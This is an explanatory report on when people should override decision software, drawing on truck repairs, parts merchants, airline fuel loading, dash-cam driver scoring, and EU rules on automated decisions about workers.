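The model assumes that technicians have no private information about breakdown risk. Harris and Yellen think this is reasonable because the two researchers could see all the sensor and fault data that technicians saw. However, *Analyzing Human Learning and Decision-Making in Heavy-Duty Fleet Management* says that heavy-vehicle inspectors have tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words, of where to look and when to stop. That project surveyed only 20 people, but most mechanics would probably agree that they learn things from a truck that its sensors don't record.

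If a technician repairs a truck because of a smell, the model must treat the repair as either unusually cheap or the result of a misjudged risk. In the second case, it counts a good repair as a mistake. If technicians also paid less attention to such signs once they had the tool, part of the apparent improvement could be a loss.

Harris and Yellen also assume that technicians' estimates of risk are right on average, even if wrong about individual trucks. If technicians had overestimated the risk for every truck, the model would underestimate the cost of repairs. That error wouldn't affect the AUC, which depends only on how technicians ranked the trucks, so the finding that their predictions improved is more secure than the dollar figures.

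The study had no comparison fleet that went through the pandemic without the tool. Its earlier data also don't cover June, July or August, when hot weather puts more strain on engines. The model adjusts for changes in cost, but any other change between the two periods that helped technicians judge risk would make the tool look more effective.

The 85% is measured against the researchers' own program, which stands in for perfect knowledge. If a better program could predict more breakdowns, more savings would be possible and the tool's share of them would be smaller. An earlier version by Harris, in *Essays in Industrial Organization* (2023), estimated technicians' beliefs with a neural network and found that the tool closed 79% of the cost gap, again entirely through lower repair costs, so the main finding held under a different method. The figures above come from the January 2024 draft, and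 Harris's CV (2025) still listed the study as a working paper in July 2025.

### Merchants at a car-parts retailer

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, report an experiment by a retailer of replacement car parts that directly tested overriding. The retailer's merchants, who manage its product range, could override decisions made by a data-driven tool, and the experiment measured how this freedom affected profit.

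The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% compared with the tool's own decisions, though the merchants presumably expected to do better.

The average combines opposite effects, because merchants increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing and reduced it for products whose sales had levelled off or were declining. Merchants' private information probably explains much of this difference. When a part fits a vehicle model that has only recently started to need repairs, the tool has few past sales to work from, and a merchant who talks to suppliers and mechanics may have information that the tool lacks. Once a part has sold steadily for eight years, most of what the merchant knows about demand is already in the sales records, so adjusting for it counts the same evidence twice.

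Growing products also tend to be a small part of a retailer's range. In a later experiment at a chain of spare-parts stores, they made up 521 of 17,476 products, or about 3%. Merchants could therefore be excellent at handling them and still lose money overall by changing the software's decisions about the other 97%.

### Changing the forecast instead of the order

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports that later experiment, which involved 24 merchants and 96 suppliers and studied a different kind of discretion, whether to let merchants override the inputs to a forecast. According to the paper's web appendix, the average product was added to about five stores and removed from about 21, so much of the money at stake depended on which stores carried which parts. Most of these changes affected the more profitable half of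 the range, where the average product was removed from about 33 stores, compared with nine in the other half.

An invented example shows how changing an input differs from changing the final decision. A depot expects to need nine water pumps during the month it takes a new order to arrive. Demand varies, so the software adds a reserve of twice the square root of the expected number:

stock = 9 + 2 × √9 = 15 pumps

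If pumps fail independently, this will be enough in about 98% of months. Suppose the parts manager then learns that more trucks of the same model are coming to the depot, which will raise expected demand to 16 pumps. If the manager enters that number as an input, the software calculates 16 + 2 × √16 = 24 pumps, which is again enough about 98% of the time. A manager who changes the order instead might raise it in proportion to demand, from 15 to 27. That is three pumps too many, because the reserve doesn't need to grow as fast as demand.

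Changing the input lets the manager supply the missing fact while the software still does the arithmetic. It also leaves a clearer record, since anyone can later check whether the depot needed 16 pumps. But it doesn't protect against a manager's wrong belief. If the extra trucks go to another depot, this one will have 24 pumps when 15 would have been enough.

### Why discretion helped in some cases and not in others

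Technicians using PredictFix still had to consider how busy the workshop was, whether the part was in stock and what the repair would cost before making a decision. The retailer's tool gave merchants a finished decision, so an override helped only if the merchant had important information that the tool lacked. That was more likely for new products than for old ones.

Harris and Yellen's results don't show whether technicians were right to leave so many flagged trucks unrepaired. The company would have had to compare their decisions with a rule such as repairing every truck that had a high-severity alert. That rule might have done reasonably well, because 12.4% of flagged trucks broke down, slightly above the average threshold of 11.5%, so a repair would often have been worth its cost. But the threshold varied widely from one truck-week to another, and the rule would have sent trucks for repair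 even when the workshop was full or the part was missing. Technicians could have beaten the rule by taking those constraints into account, or done worse than it by missing alerts.

A fleet's parts manager is in much the same position as the retailer's merchants. The software has a long record of demand for a water pump that fits trucks the fleet has run for ten years, so the manager should usually accept its order. The record is short for parts that fit a model the fleet bought last spring, and a technician who has already replaced the same hose on three of the new trucks may be able to predict next month's demand better than the software can.

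## Why do airline dispatchers and captains load more fuel than the software recommends?

Dispatchers and captains load more fuel than the software recommends mainly because a shortage is so much worse than a surplus. A parts manager who orders too few water pumps can usually get another one sent, but an aircraft that runs low on fuel has to land. Dispatchers and captains also have good reasons to distrust some of the software's figures, and in some cases they may be protecting themselves from blame.

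### What goes into the tanks

Most of the fuel on an American domestic flight is mission fuel, which flight planning software calculates from the route, the winds and the aircraft. The law also requires a reserve for 45 minutes of flying and, if the forecast at the destination is bad enough, alternate fuel for reaching another airport. Contingency fuel covers whatever makes a flight burn more than planned, such as a detour around a storm. The software recommends an amount, and the dispatcher decides how much to load.

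In *Changing Fuel Loading Behavior to Improve Airline Fuel Efficiency*, Kang (2017) uses "discretionary fuel" for everything the dispatcher chooses to add: contingency fuel, fuel for a first alternate airport that the weather didn't require, and fuel for any second alternate. Airlines often use the term more narrowly, for fuel that the captain adds to the finished plan.

Unused fuel isn't wasted, because the aircraft can burn it on the next flight. The cost comes from carrying the extra weight. For an Airbus A319, Kang's figures give:

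pounds burned per pound carried = 0.020 + 0.000046 × miles flown

Carrying 1,000 pounds of unused fuel on a 1,000-mile flight burns about 66 pounds of fuel, which costs about $30 at $3 a gallon. That is a small amount for one flight, but a large airline operates thousands of flights a day.

Kang estimated that six American airlines spent $1.16 billion in 2012 on carrying fuel they didn't use, not counting the required reserve. The airlines had reported each aircraft's weight at departure and the fuel it burned, but not the fuel left at the end, so Kang calculated this by subtracting the weight of the empty aircraft, the load and the fuel burned from the departure weight.

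The $1.16 billion is better read as an upper limit on savings than as a measure of waste. It includes alternate fuel that the law required, and Kang says that airlines couldn't save all of it without unacceptable risk. One airline accounts for $605 million of the total. The estimate may also be too high. At another airline, where Kang could check the method, aircraft seemed to weigh 3,500 to 9,200 pounds more than the reference figures. If the six airlines' aircraft were also heavier than assumed, Kang counted some of their weight as fuel.

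### How the software uses past flights

Kang had much more detailed records from a seventh airline, whose software recommended an amount called statistical contingency fuel. For each flight in the past year between the same two airports at the same scheduled hour, the software subtracts the planned fuel from the fuel burned and converts the difference to minutes of flying. It then fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to these differences and calculates the 95th and 99th percentiles. If a dispatcher loads the 99th-percentile amount, 99 flights in 100 should land without touching the reserve.

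A percentile estimated from few flights can be very inaccurate. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of nine minutes, which is typical of Kang's data. With 365 past flights, the estimated 99th percentile will usually be within about two minutes of the true one. With 30 flights, it could easily be six minutes too high or too low. Using the worst of the 30 flights instead is also unreliable, because there is a 74% chance that none of them reached the true 99th percentile.

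The bell curve also causes errors, and they are largest for the rare bad flights that worry dispatchers most. A319 flights at this airline burned an average of 9.8 minutes less fuel than planned, with a standard deviation of 9.3 minutes. A bell curve with those values puts the 95th percentile at 5.5 minutes over plan, close to the actual 5.7. But it puts the 99th percentile at about 12 minutes over, when the actual figure was 16.

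The past flights the software uses may also be too different from today's. The airline's software ignored aircraft type, although the 95th percentile was 5.7 minutes of fuel for the A319 and 21.2 for the MD-88, an older jet. If the two types flew a route equally often, the software would recommend about 19 minutes for both, which is 13 minutes more than the A319 needs and about two and a half fewer than the MD-88 does.

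The software also ignored the day's forecast. Kang found that a forecast of thunderstorms at the destination raised the 95th percentile by about six minutes and the 99th by about 13. A dispatcher who adds fuel because of that forecast is using relevant information that the software lacks. (Some of last year's flights met storms too, so the recommendation already covers part of the risk.)

### The newsvendor rule

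Even a perfect set of percentiles doesn't settle which one to load. Economists have a rule for this, named after a newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one:

percentile to load = shortage cost / (shortage cost + excess cost)

Suppose an unneeded minute of fuel costs $1 to carry and a missing minute costs $99. The dispatcher should load to the 99th percentile of fuel need, because 99 / (99 + 1) = 0.99. If there is a 2% chance that the flight will need one more minute of fuel, adding it has an expected benefit of 0.02 × $99 = $1.98 and an expected cost of 0.98 × $1 = $0.98, so it is worth adding. The expected benefit and cost are equal when the chance is 1%, and below that the extra minute costs more than it saves on average.

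The table shows the rule applied to an invented route where fuel burn follows a true bell curve centered on the planned amount, with a standard deviation of eight minutes of fuel.

| Cost of a missing minute compared with an extra one | Percentile to load | Contingency fuel |
|---|---|---|
| **19 times** | 95th | 13 minutes |
| **99 times** | 99th | 19 minutes |
| **1,200 times** | 99.92nd | 25 minutes |
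| **10,000 times** | 99.99th | 30 minutes |

A dispatcher who loads 25 minutes of contingency fuel when the software recommends 19 may accept the software's forecast for the flight and disagree only with the cost it assigns to a shortage. More data on past flights won't resolve that disagreement, because the airline has to decide what cost to assign.

### How heavily dispatchers weigh a shortage

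Kang applied the newsvendor rule in reverse, calculating the cost ratio that would make dispatchers' actual fuel loads the best choice. On average, the 96 dispatchers treated a missing minute of fuel as about 1,200 times as costly as an extra one. A missing minute would come out of the 45-minute reserve, so most such shortages would end in a safe landing.

The figure of 1,200 is only a rough guide. In the table, about five more minutes of fuel can raise the implied ratio from 1,200 to 10,000, so small errors in the estimated distribution have a large effect. Kang assumed a bell curve, and if bad flights are more common than the curve predicts, the true ratio is lower. A few dispatchers with extremely high ratios also raise the average.

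The airline's records show that on 99.96% of flights, the discretionary fuel was more than enough to cover any overrun. Dispatchers were therefore loading well beyond the 99th percentile, whatever their reasons.

### What better estimates could save

Kang tested two ways to improve the software's recommendations, using past flights from the seventh airline. The first used machine learning to predict fuel burn and recommended enough fuel to cover the likely error in the prediction. Kang estimated it would save $61.5 million a year, with about the same share of flights using their reserve fuel. The second kept the airline's existing fuel predictions but calculated contingency fuel from aircraft type, weather forecasts and past traffic. It would save about $19 million a year at a similar level of risk.

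Kang and Mark Hansen later published the second method in *Quantile Regression–Based Estimation of Dynamic Statistical Contingency Fuel* (2021), which estimates savings of $19 million to $65 million. Only the lower figure keeps the risk of a fuel shortage at its current level, and the higher one depends on accepting more shortages. In Kang's dissertation, if dispatchers had loaded exactly the improved 95th percentile, 3.2% of test flights would have used some of their reserve, compared with 0.02% under the dispatchers' own loads. To bring the risk back down, Kang had to multiply the recommendation by 3.2 on flights without bad weather, which removed about three-quarters of the saving.

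The evidence for equal safety is also limited. Kang tested the recommendations on about 74,000 flights, and 0.02% of those is only about 15 flights, too few to rule out a modest increase in risk.

Bad weather calls for more fuel, but it is also when dispatchers seem to overload most. With the improved 99th percentile, adjusted to keep the risk similar, the saving was 194 pounds of fuel per flight when the forecast was bad and 47 pounds otherwise. All these savings assume dispatchers would follow the new recommendations exactly. If they kept adding their usual margin on top, the airline would save much less.

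Researchers from Delft University of Technology and the airline KLM later found smaller gains. In *Contingency Fuel Prediction with Explainable Machine Learning for Airline Operations*, Lothaller, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a major European airline's flights from 2023 and 2024, then tested it on 74,598 flights from January to April 2025. They compared it with the statistical method the airline had used since 1986, which already accounted for aircraft type and aimed for higher percentiles at riskier destinations.

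The new model cut the fuel burned in carrying the excess by about 11%, with a similar share of flights dipping into their alternate fuel. The saving came to 235 tonnes over the four months, worth about $162,000, or roughly three kilograms per flight. Alternatively, the airline could burn as much as before and have about 22% fewer flights dip into alternate fuel. Lothaller and colleagues say that the savings are not large. They compared their model with the old software's recommendations, whereas Kang compared new recommendations with what dispatchers loaded. This suggests that much of the potential saving would come from reducing the fuel people add to the recommendation.

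The Delft test covered no summer flights, and no dispatcher or pilot used the model. The researchers also compared many percentile settings on the test flights themselves, so an airline that had to choose one in advance might do worse. Rare events remained difficult to predict. When the model was set to load enough fuel for 99.8% of flights, it did so for only 99.5%, so 0.5% of flights fell short instead of the intended 0.2%.

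Lothaller and colleagues hope that pilots will add less fuel if they can see the reasons for each recommendation. In one example, forecast wind gusts added 1.4 minutes to a recommendation of 8.3 minutes. Seeing this could reassure a captain who was about to add fuel for the same gusts, but the researchers didn't test whether it would.

### Caution or fear of blame?

A dispatcher doesn't pay for the fuel but may have to explain a diversion. A reasonably cautious dispatcher loads enough to cover a percentile of possible fuel use chosen for the full consequences of a shortage, including any danger to the people on board. Dispatchers trying to avoid blame load more than that, because a shortage would hurt them personally while a surplus would hardly affect them.

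Suppose each extra minute of fuel costs the airline $2 and each missing minute costs it $1,000 on average. The ratio is 500, so the dispatcher should load about 23 minutes on the invented route above. A dispatcher who gives the $1,000 its full weight but counts only ten cents of the $2 will act on a ratio of 10,000 and load 30 minutes. Another dispatcher who considers only the airline's costs, but believes a missing minute costs it $20,000, will also load 30 minutes, and their records will look identical.

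Kang's data don't show which of these motives led dispatchers to add fuel. Kang calls the estimated weight a "perceived safety cost" and takes it as a sign of how much dispatchers focus on safety, but the calculation would give the same result if they feared a reprimand instead.

A survey of the dispatchers doesn't settle the matter either. It covered environmental views, personal habits and attitudes to risk, but none of the questions Kang reports is about discipline or blame. Dispatchers who described themselves as attentive to detail gave less weight to shortages. Neither prudence nor a taste for risk had a significant effect, though most of the questions on those two traits concerned personal investments.

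An airline could test whether fear of blame contributes to the extra fuel by changing the consequences for staff without changing the flying risk. It could promise on some routes that nobody who loads the recommended amount will have to justify a diversion. If fuel loads on those routes then fell compared with similar routes, fear of blame was probably part of the reason. If they didn't fall, and dispatchers believed the promise, caution or distrust of the software would be a more likely explanation. The difference matters because better forecasts can reduce justified caution but won't do much to reduce a dispatcher's fear of the chief pilot.

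### Ranking captains by extra fuel

Some airlines try to reduce extra fuel by showing captains how they compare with their colleagues. In June 2025, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau published confidential complaints about one such programme at an unnamed airline, along with replies from the airline and the aviation regulator. According to *Part 121 flight crew discouraged from uploading additional discretionary fuel*, in September 2023 the airline began sending captains information about the fuel they added beyond the flight plan. The pilots who complained said each captain received a graph comparing them with every other captain in the fleet.

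These pilots also said that the airline had emailed the top 2% and required them to justify any addition of more than 1,000 kilograms, less than 30 minutes of flying. They saw this as an implied threat of discipline and worried that captains might try to move down the graph by taking less fuel than they thought necessary.

The airline replied that it had contacted only 1% of captains, who consistently added 180% to 260% more fuel than their peers. It said it wanted to understand their reasons and had never suggested punishment. It also said that its flight plans already allowed for weather, traffic and known airspace closures, and that its newsletter had told pilots to expect to carry more fuel on the east coast in December and January.

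Both accounts could be accurate, because a captain can feel threatened by an email that its sender considers educational. The ATSB report gives no figures on whether captains loaded less fuel after the programme began or whether any flight ran short, so it can't show whether the ranking was harmful or useful.

A ranking of captains by extra fuel partly measures what kind of flying each one does, and it puts someone at the top even when every captain has chosen well. One of the pilots gave the example of a captain who works late shifts and often arrives shortly before an airport's night curfew. That captain has more reason to carry fuel for a diversion than a colleague who flies in the morning. A trucking company that ranked dispatchers by the number of routes they rejected would have the same problem, since a dispatcher covering a city centre full of roadworks could come top without making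 any bad decisions.

Comparing captains on the same route, aircraft, season and hour would be fairer, but it wouldn't show whose extra fuel was justified. If two captains each make 400 flights a year, and one loads enough fuel for 99.9% of flights and the other for 99.99%, the first has about a 67% chance of a year without a shortfall and the second about 96%. One year without a shortfall is therefore weak evidence of which captain is choosing better. An airline can learn more by pooling captains' reasons for adding fuel. If many add it for the same evening arrival, the plan for that flight probably needs correcting.

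Ranking captains by fuel use also changes their personal incentives without necessarily improving their decisions. A captain who used to add fuel for fear of having to explain a diversion may now leave it behind for fear of having to explain a poor ranking, and neither fear reflects the airline's real costs.

### Who shares the decision

Australia's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority, rejected the pilots' complaint. It said the airline and the captain are jointly responsible for the amount of fuel. The airline must have a fuel policy that meets the rules, and a captain who believes the planned amount is insufficient must make sure the aircraft carries enough. The regulator thought the airline could reasonably ask such a captain why its policy had fallen short. It found that the policy complied with the regulations and took no further action.

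On this view, a captain can't use the software's recommendation to excuse a shortage, and the airline remains responsible for an inadequate policy even though captains can add fuel. However, the regulator was judging whether the programme complied with the law, and it had no evidence on how captains responded to the programme.

In the United States, the captain and the dispatcher share responsibility for the fuel load, so both must agree to it. Dinler, Kumar and colleagues interviewed seven pilots from three American low-cost airlines about this process for *Low-Cost Airline Pilots on Exercising Fuel-Loading Policies* (2026). The dispatcher proposes a load, and a captain who disagrees asks for more. At one airline, captains had to consult the dispatcher before adding more than 300 pounds, which is about three minutes of flying at the average rate of fuel use in Kang's data.

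The pilots disagreed about whether this arrangement helped. One said dispatchers were happy to add fuel if he gave a reason, and another saw the need for agreement as an extra safety check. But when one airline's policy was new, frequent calls to dispatchers took time away from preparing the flight. Crews are most likely to request more fuel when a flight is late or the weather is poor, which is also when they have the least time to ask.

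Several pilots worried that carrying less fuel left them with fewer options in the air. Others saw a business risk rather than a safety risk, because the 45-minute reserve was still there. Some also described carrying thousands of pounds of extra fuel when it was cheaper at the departure airport than at the destination, including an extra 10,000 pounds on one flight from Atlanta to Chicago. The practice makes financial sense, but captains may be harder to persuade that a few hundred pounds for bad weather is wasteful when they see it.

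Seven volunteers can't show how common these experiences are, and Dinler and colleagues had no fuel records to compare with the pilots' accounts. There is also little evidence that pressure to save fuel has caused accidents. After a Pegasus Airlines jet ran off a runway in Istanbul in 2020, killing three people, the press asked whether the airline's fuel policy had discouraged the crew from abandoning the landing. Dinler and colleagues report that the official investigation did not identify fuel pressure as a contributing factor.

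## What must a manager check before acting on an automated judgement about a driver?

Before acting on an automated judgement about a driver, a manager must check whether the event happened, whether this driver was at the wheel, and whether the driver had a good reason for it. A truck driver can lose points for something another motorist did, whereas captains ranked by extra fuel had chosen that fuel themselves. If the driver could lose pay or a job, the manager also needs the power to reject the software's conclusion.

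### From a hard brake to a score

A telematics unit contains an accelerometer, a sensor that measures how quickly the truck speeds up, slows down or turns. The vendor sets a limit, and the software records an event whenever a reading passes it. Suppose the limit for hard braking is 8 mph per second. If a truck slows from 55 mph to 30 in three seconds, it loses about 8.3 mph per second, so the software records a hard brake.

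Cameras can detect events that an accelerometer can't, such as a driver holding a phone or showing signs of drowsiness. IEEE Spectrum reports that drowsiness cameras from Samsara, Motive and Nauto first sound an alert in the cab. If the driver keeps driving and still shows these signs, the system can contact the fleet manager.

Software then combines the events into a score. Vendors use different formulas, but an invented one shows the steps:

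score = 100 − penalty points / thousands of miles driven

Suppose a hard brake adds one penalty point, phone use adds five, and a driver's score is 100 minus the points per 1,000 miles. In a month, Truck 12's driver covers 2,000 miles, brakes hard six times and gets two phone alerts. That makes 16 points and a score of 100 − 16 / 2 = 92. If both phone alerts were false, the score should have been 97.

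Errors can enter at every step. A loose telematics unit can record a jolt as a hard brake, and a camera system can misclassify a drink as a phone. If two drivers share a truck and the second forgets to log in, the first driver gets the second driver's points. The vendor also decides how heavily to weight each event, and may have little evidence that one phone alert is as dangerous as five hard brakes.

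Like the captains' fuel ranking, the score also partly measures the kind of work each driver does. If city drivers average eight hard brakes per 1,000 miles and motorway drivers average one, a city driver with six is doing better than the average city driver but still scores lower than a motorway driver with two.

Even a correct reading doesn't show why the driver braked. If a car cuts in front of Truck 12 and stops, the driver may avoid a crash by braking hard. The accelerometer could give the same reading for a driver who was following too closely and looked up late. Footage from the seconds before the event can distinguish the two cases by showing how much room the driver had left. A manager who sees only the score might give the first driver dangerous advice to brake more gently.

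In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled on a similar failure to consider context, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The court found it unlawful that the delivery company Deliveroo's system cut riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike. Scores can also make work more dangerous. Platform drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings.

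### Why most alerts about a rare act can be false

Most of a camera's alerts can be wrong even if the camera is right nearly all the time. Suppose ten drivers each drive about 167 hours in a month, or 1,000 ten-minute periods. One uses a phone in 100 of those periods and the other nine never do. The camera catches 95% of the periods with phone use and wrongly flags 3% of the others.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
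|---|---|---|---|
| **Phone in use** | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| **No phone in use** | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| **All periods** | 392 | 9,608 | 10,000 |

The camera classifies about 97% of periods correctly, but only 95 of its 392 alerts (24%) are true. Periods without phone use are 99 times as common as periods with it, so even a low error rate produces more false alerts than true ones. A manager who disciplined drivers over single alerts would be wrong about three times in four.

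Counting alerts by driver is more informative. The nine careful drivers get about 30 alerts each, all of them false, while the phone user gets about 122 and so stands out. But this works only if false alerts are spread evenly across drivers. Suppose one of the careful drivers habitually rests a hand against an ear, and the camera wrongly flags 12% of that driver's periods. That driver gets 120 alerts, and a manager can't tell the two apart by their counts.

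Suppose two drivers have the same number of phone-use alerts, but only one of them uses a phone. Repeated alerts with the same cause don't add new evidence, but a manager can tell the drivers apart by watching the clips. In a random sample of 20 clips from each driver, about 16 of the phone user's would show a phone and none of the other driver's would.

A vendor can reduce false alerts by making the camera less sensitive, but the camera will then miss more phone use. If it wrongly flagged only 0.5% of the periods without phone use and caught 70% of those with it, about 70 of its 120 alerts would be true, and it would miss 30 periods of phone use instead of five. That trade-off may suit discipline but not a warning sound in the cab, where a false alert only briefly irritates the driver.

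### How good are the cameras, and does coaching help?

The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *AI Dash Cam Performance Benchmark Testing* (2025), which Motive paid for, compared how well cameras from Motive, Samsara and Lytx detected unsafe driving. It also collected the views of 188 commercial drivers. Fleet Maintenance reports that Motive's camera produced three to four times as many alerts for unsafe driving on the test track as the other two. Nauto also commissioned a test from the institute, and Security Informed reports that Nauto's product stood out for accuracy and speed.

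Having a university run the test gives some protection against bias, but the sponsor can still choose which products and behaviours to test. A track test also mainly measures what a camera misses. When a driver performs unsafe acts on purpose, every alert for one of them is correct, so a more sensitive camera looks better. On an ordinary working day, that sensitivity could produce more false alerts.

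In *AI Dash Cam Performance Testing*, the institute warns that its tests used only one driver in specific, controlled conditions, and did not assess whether the camera changed how people drove or prevented crashes.

Evidence from everyday driving comes mostly from private cars. Teoh and Cicchino (2025), in *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, surveyed 3,475 American owners for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Of those who used the system, 97% had received at least one distraction alert in the previous 30 days and 37% had received a drowsiness alert. These owners thought some of the alerts were false. A truck driver may have to answer for a false alert that a car owner could ignore.

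A carrier can estimate what share of its alerts are false by having someone watch a random sample of clips. It should do this separately for each type of alert, because a camera that detects phones well may detect drowsiness poorly. Driving for Better Business' *AI dash cams* says many safety teams are overwhelmed by alerts they aren't sure they can trust.

Vendors claim much larger reductions in crashes than the evidence supports. Security Informed repeats Nauto's figure of 40% to 80% fewer collisions, which comes from Nauto's customer data. In a company survey cited by Fleet Maintenance, 53% of 1,110 fleets said coaching had led to fewer accidents. Fleets often buy cameras after a bad year, and a bad year is usually followed by a better one even without cameras. A fleet that averages ten crashes a year will have seven or fewer in about one year out of five by chance alone.

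Bell and colleagues at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health published better evidence in 2017, from a controlled comparison using commercial vehicles in the oil and gas industry. Drivers who got warning lights in the cab and video coaching from a supervisor reduced their risky driving significantly more than drivers who got no feedback, but drivers who got only the lights did not. The results support coaching, but its effect on crashes is uncertain because the researchers measured risky driving. They also give little reason to expect the same benefit from using the footage to punish drivers, since the researchers tested coaching, not punishment.

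### When managers can change the rating

Human review can correct a wrong score, but it can also bring back the favouritism that the score was meant to remove. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys. They asked 242 experienced managers to evaluate a hypothetical employee with the help of an algorithm that scored the employee's customer relationships. About 60% of managers used the algorithm when it recommended a high rating, and about 42% when it recommended a low one.

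The managers who avoided low ratings were worried about damaging their relationship with the employee, rather than convinced that the algorithm was technically flawed. A fleet manager might similarly find a reason to excuse a well-liked driver's hard-braking score, but accept the same score without question for a driver they hardly know.

Letting managers adjust the final rating did not make them more willing to use a low one. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, similar freedom did make participants more willing to use an algorithm's predictions, but they were predicting strangers' test results and had no relationship to protect.

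Managers were more willing to use the algorithm when they could change how much weight it gave to different parts of the customer feedback. With this control, 63% of those who received a low rating used the algorithm, about the same as for a high rating. The researchers found that the control helped because managers felt they understood the algorithm's reasoning. Time spent experimenting with it and a general sense of autonomy made no difference.

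The result is encouraging about acceptance, but it doesn't show that the ratings became fairer. A manager who can change the weights might choose weights that favour a particular person. A carrier that tries this should let managers debate a single set of weights for all drivers before they see anyone's score. A manager who thinks hard braking counts for too much in city traffic may well be right, and the change should then apply to every city driver.

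### The Uber and Ola rulings

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal issued three linked judgments about what counts as human review. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola wanted information about how the companies' software had treated them. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, they were entitled to an explanation of the software's logic if it had made significant decisions about them automatically. The court therefore had to decide whether the software had made such decisions.

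In one case, British drivers asked how Uber matched them with passengers, set prices in advance and calculated their average ratings. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of that judgment, says that Uber had accused six drivers of fraud or other harmful activity and deactivated them, closing their access to the app. According to WageIndicator, the Ola case concerned a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how Ola assigned journeys. The third case concerned Uber drivers who were notified that their accounts had been closed for fraud. They lost a significant part of their income, and WageIndicator notes that there had been no personal contact.

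The lower court accepted Uber's argument that people had reviewed the algorithms' decisions. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, reports that the appeal court rejected it and found that, on the facts, the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act". The appeal court treated the deactivations as automated decisions, along with ride allocation, pricing, driver ratings and fraud scores.

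The companies also could not cite trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining a decision, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In October 2023, a court found that Uber had failed to comply with the April decision and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance.

A carrier should expect the same scrutiny if it says that a manager reviewed a dismissal. A record of what the manager looked at, what the driver said, and how often managers have rejected the software's recommendations would be stronger evidence than a name on a form. If managers have accepted 500 recommendations out of 500, a court may reasonably doubt that they were actually reviewing them.

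### What European law requires now

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions, for example where the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person must then be able to get human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Dismissal and suspension without pay clearly have significant effects, though an invitation to a coaching session probably doesn't.

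Having a person make the final decision may not be enough to avoid Article 22. In a December 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The same reasoning could apply to a telematics vendor's driver score if carriers dismiss almost everyone who scores below a certain number.

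In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority applied Article 22 on a much larger scale, fining Uber €824,990,000 after complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software had automatically deactivated accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about this. Uber has appealed.

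The Dutch data protection authority and Uber disagree about the role people played in decisions affecting drivers. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* reports that the authority concluded there was no meaningful human involvement. Știrile ProTV's *Uber, amendă de aproape un miliard de dolari în Europa* reports Uber's reply that suspensions for fraud were usually short, that it never automated permanent deactivations, and that low ratings led to the deactivation of only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports that Uber told reporters the suspension process ended in 2021 and ratings-based deactivation in 2022.

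Uber's system checked for signs of fraud such as unnecessary detours to raise the fare. A driver may also take a detour because a road is closed, but can't explain that before an automatic suspension.

The Platform Work Directive adds rules for people who get work through a digital platform, such as a ride-hailing or delivery app. Punto Informatico's *Gig economy* explains that a person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation and a human review, and platforms may not process data about their emotional state or private conversations. These protections cover self-employed workers as well as employees. A platform that directs and controls the work must also treat the worker as an employee unless it can prove otherwise, as Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) notes.

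*Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that all but four EU countries missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to put the directive into national law. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Germany's labour ministry confirmed that it was late and promised a draft soon, according to *Keine Verbesserung für Lieferfahrer* (dpa-AFX, 2026).

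The delay matters because a directive generally can't be used against a private company until governments pass the laws it requires. If an app closes a courier's account in Berlin, the courier still has to rely mainly on the GDPR, while a courier in Milan can use the new rules.

The EU's AI Act will add duties for ordinary carriers. It classes AI as high-risk if it is meant to help decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to people's behaviour, or monitor and evaluate their performance. The vendor must design such a system so that a person can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The carrier must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and tell workers before it starts using the system. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December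 2027.

Some driver scores may fall outside the AI Act, which is not meant to cover programs that only follow rules people wrote, such as deducting a point whenever braking passes a fixed limit. That exclusion does not apply to a camera that has learned to recognise a phone. The GDPR applies to both kinds of system.

The EU AI Act already bans AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble says that fatigue is not an emotion and uses detecting tiredness in professional drivers as an example, so the ban does not cover drowsiness cameras. It probably does prohibit a camera that rates how cheerful a driver looks to customers.

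| | Drivers employed by an ordinary carrier | Self-employed drivers on a platform | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GDPR, Article 22** | Yes | Yes | May 2018 |
| **Platform Work Directive** | No | Yes, once national law includes it | Deadline of 2 December 2026 |
| **AI Act, employment duties** | Yes | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
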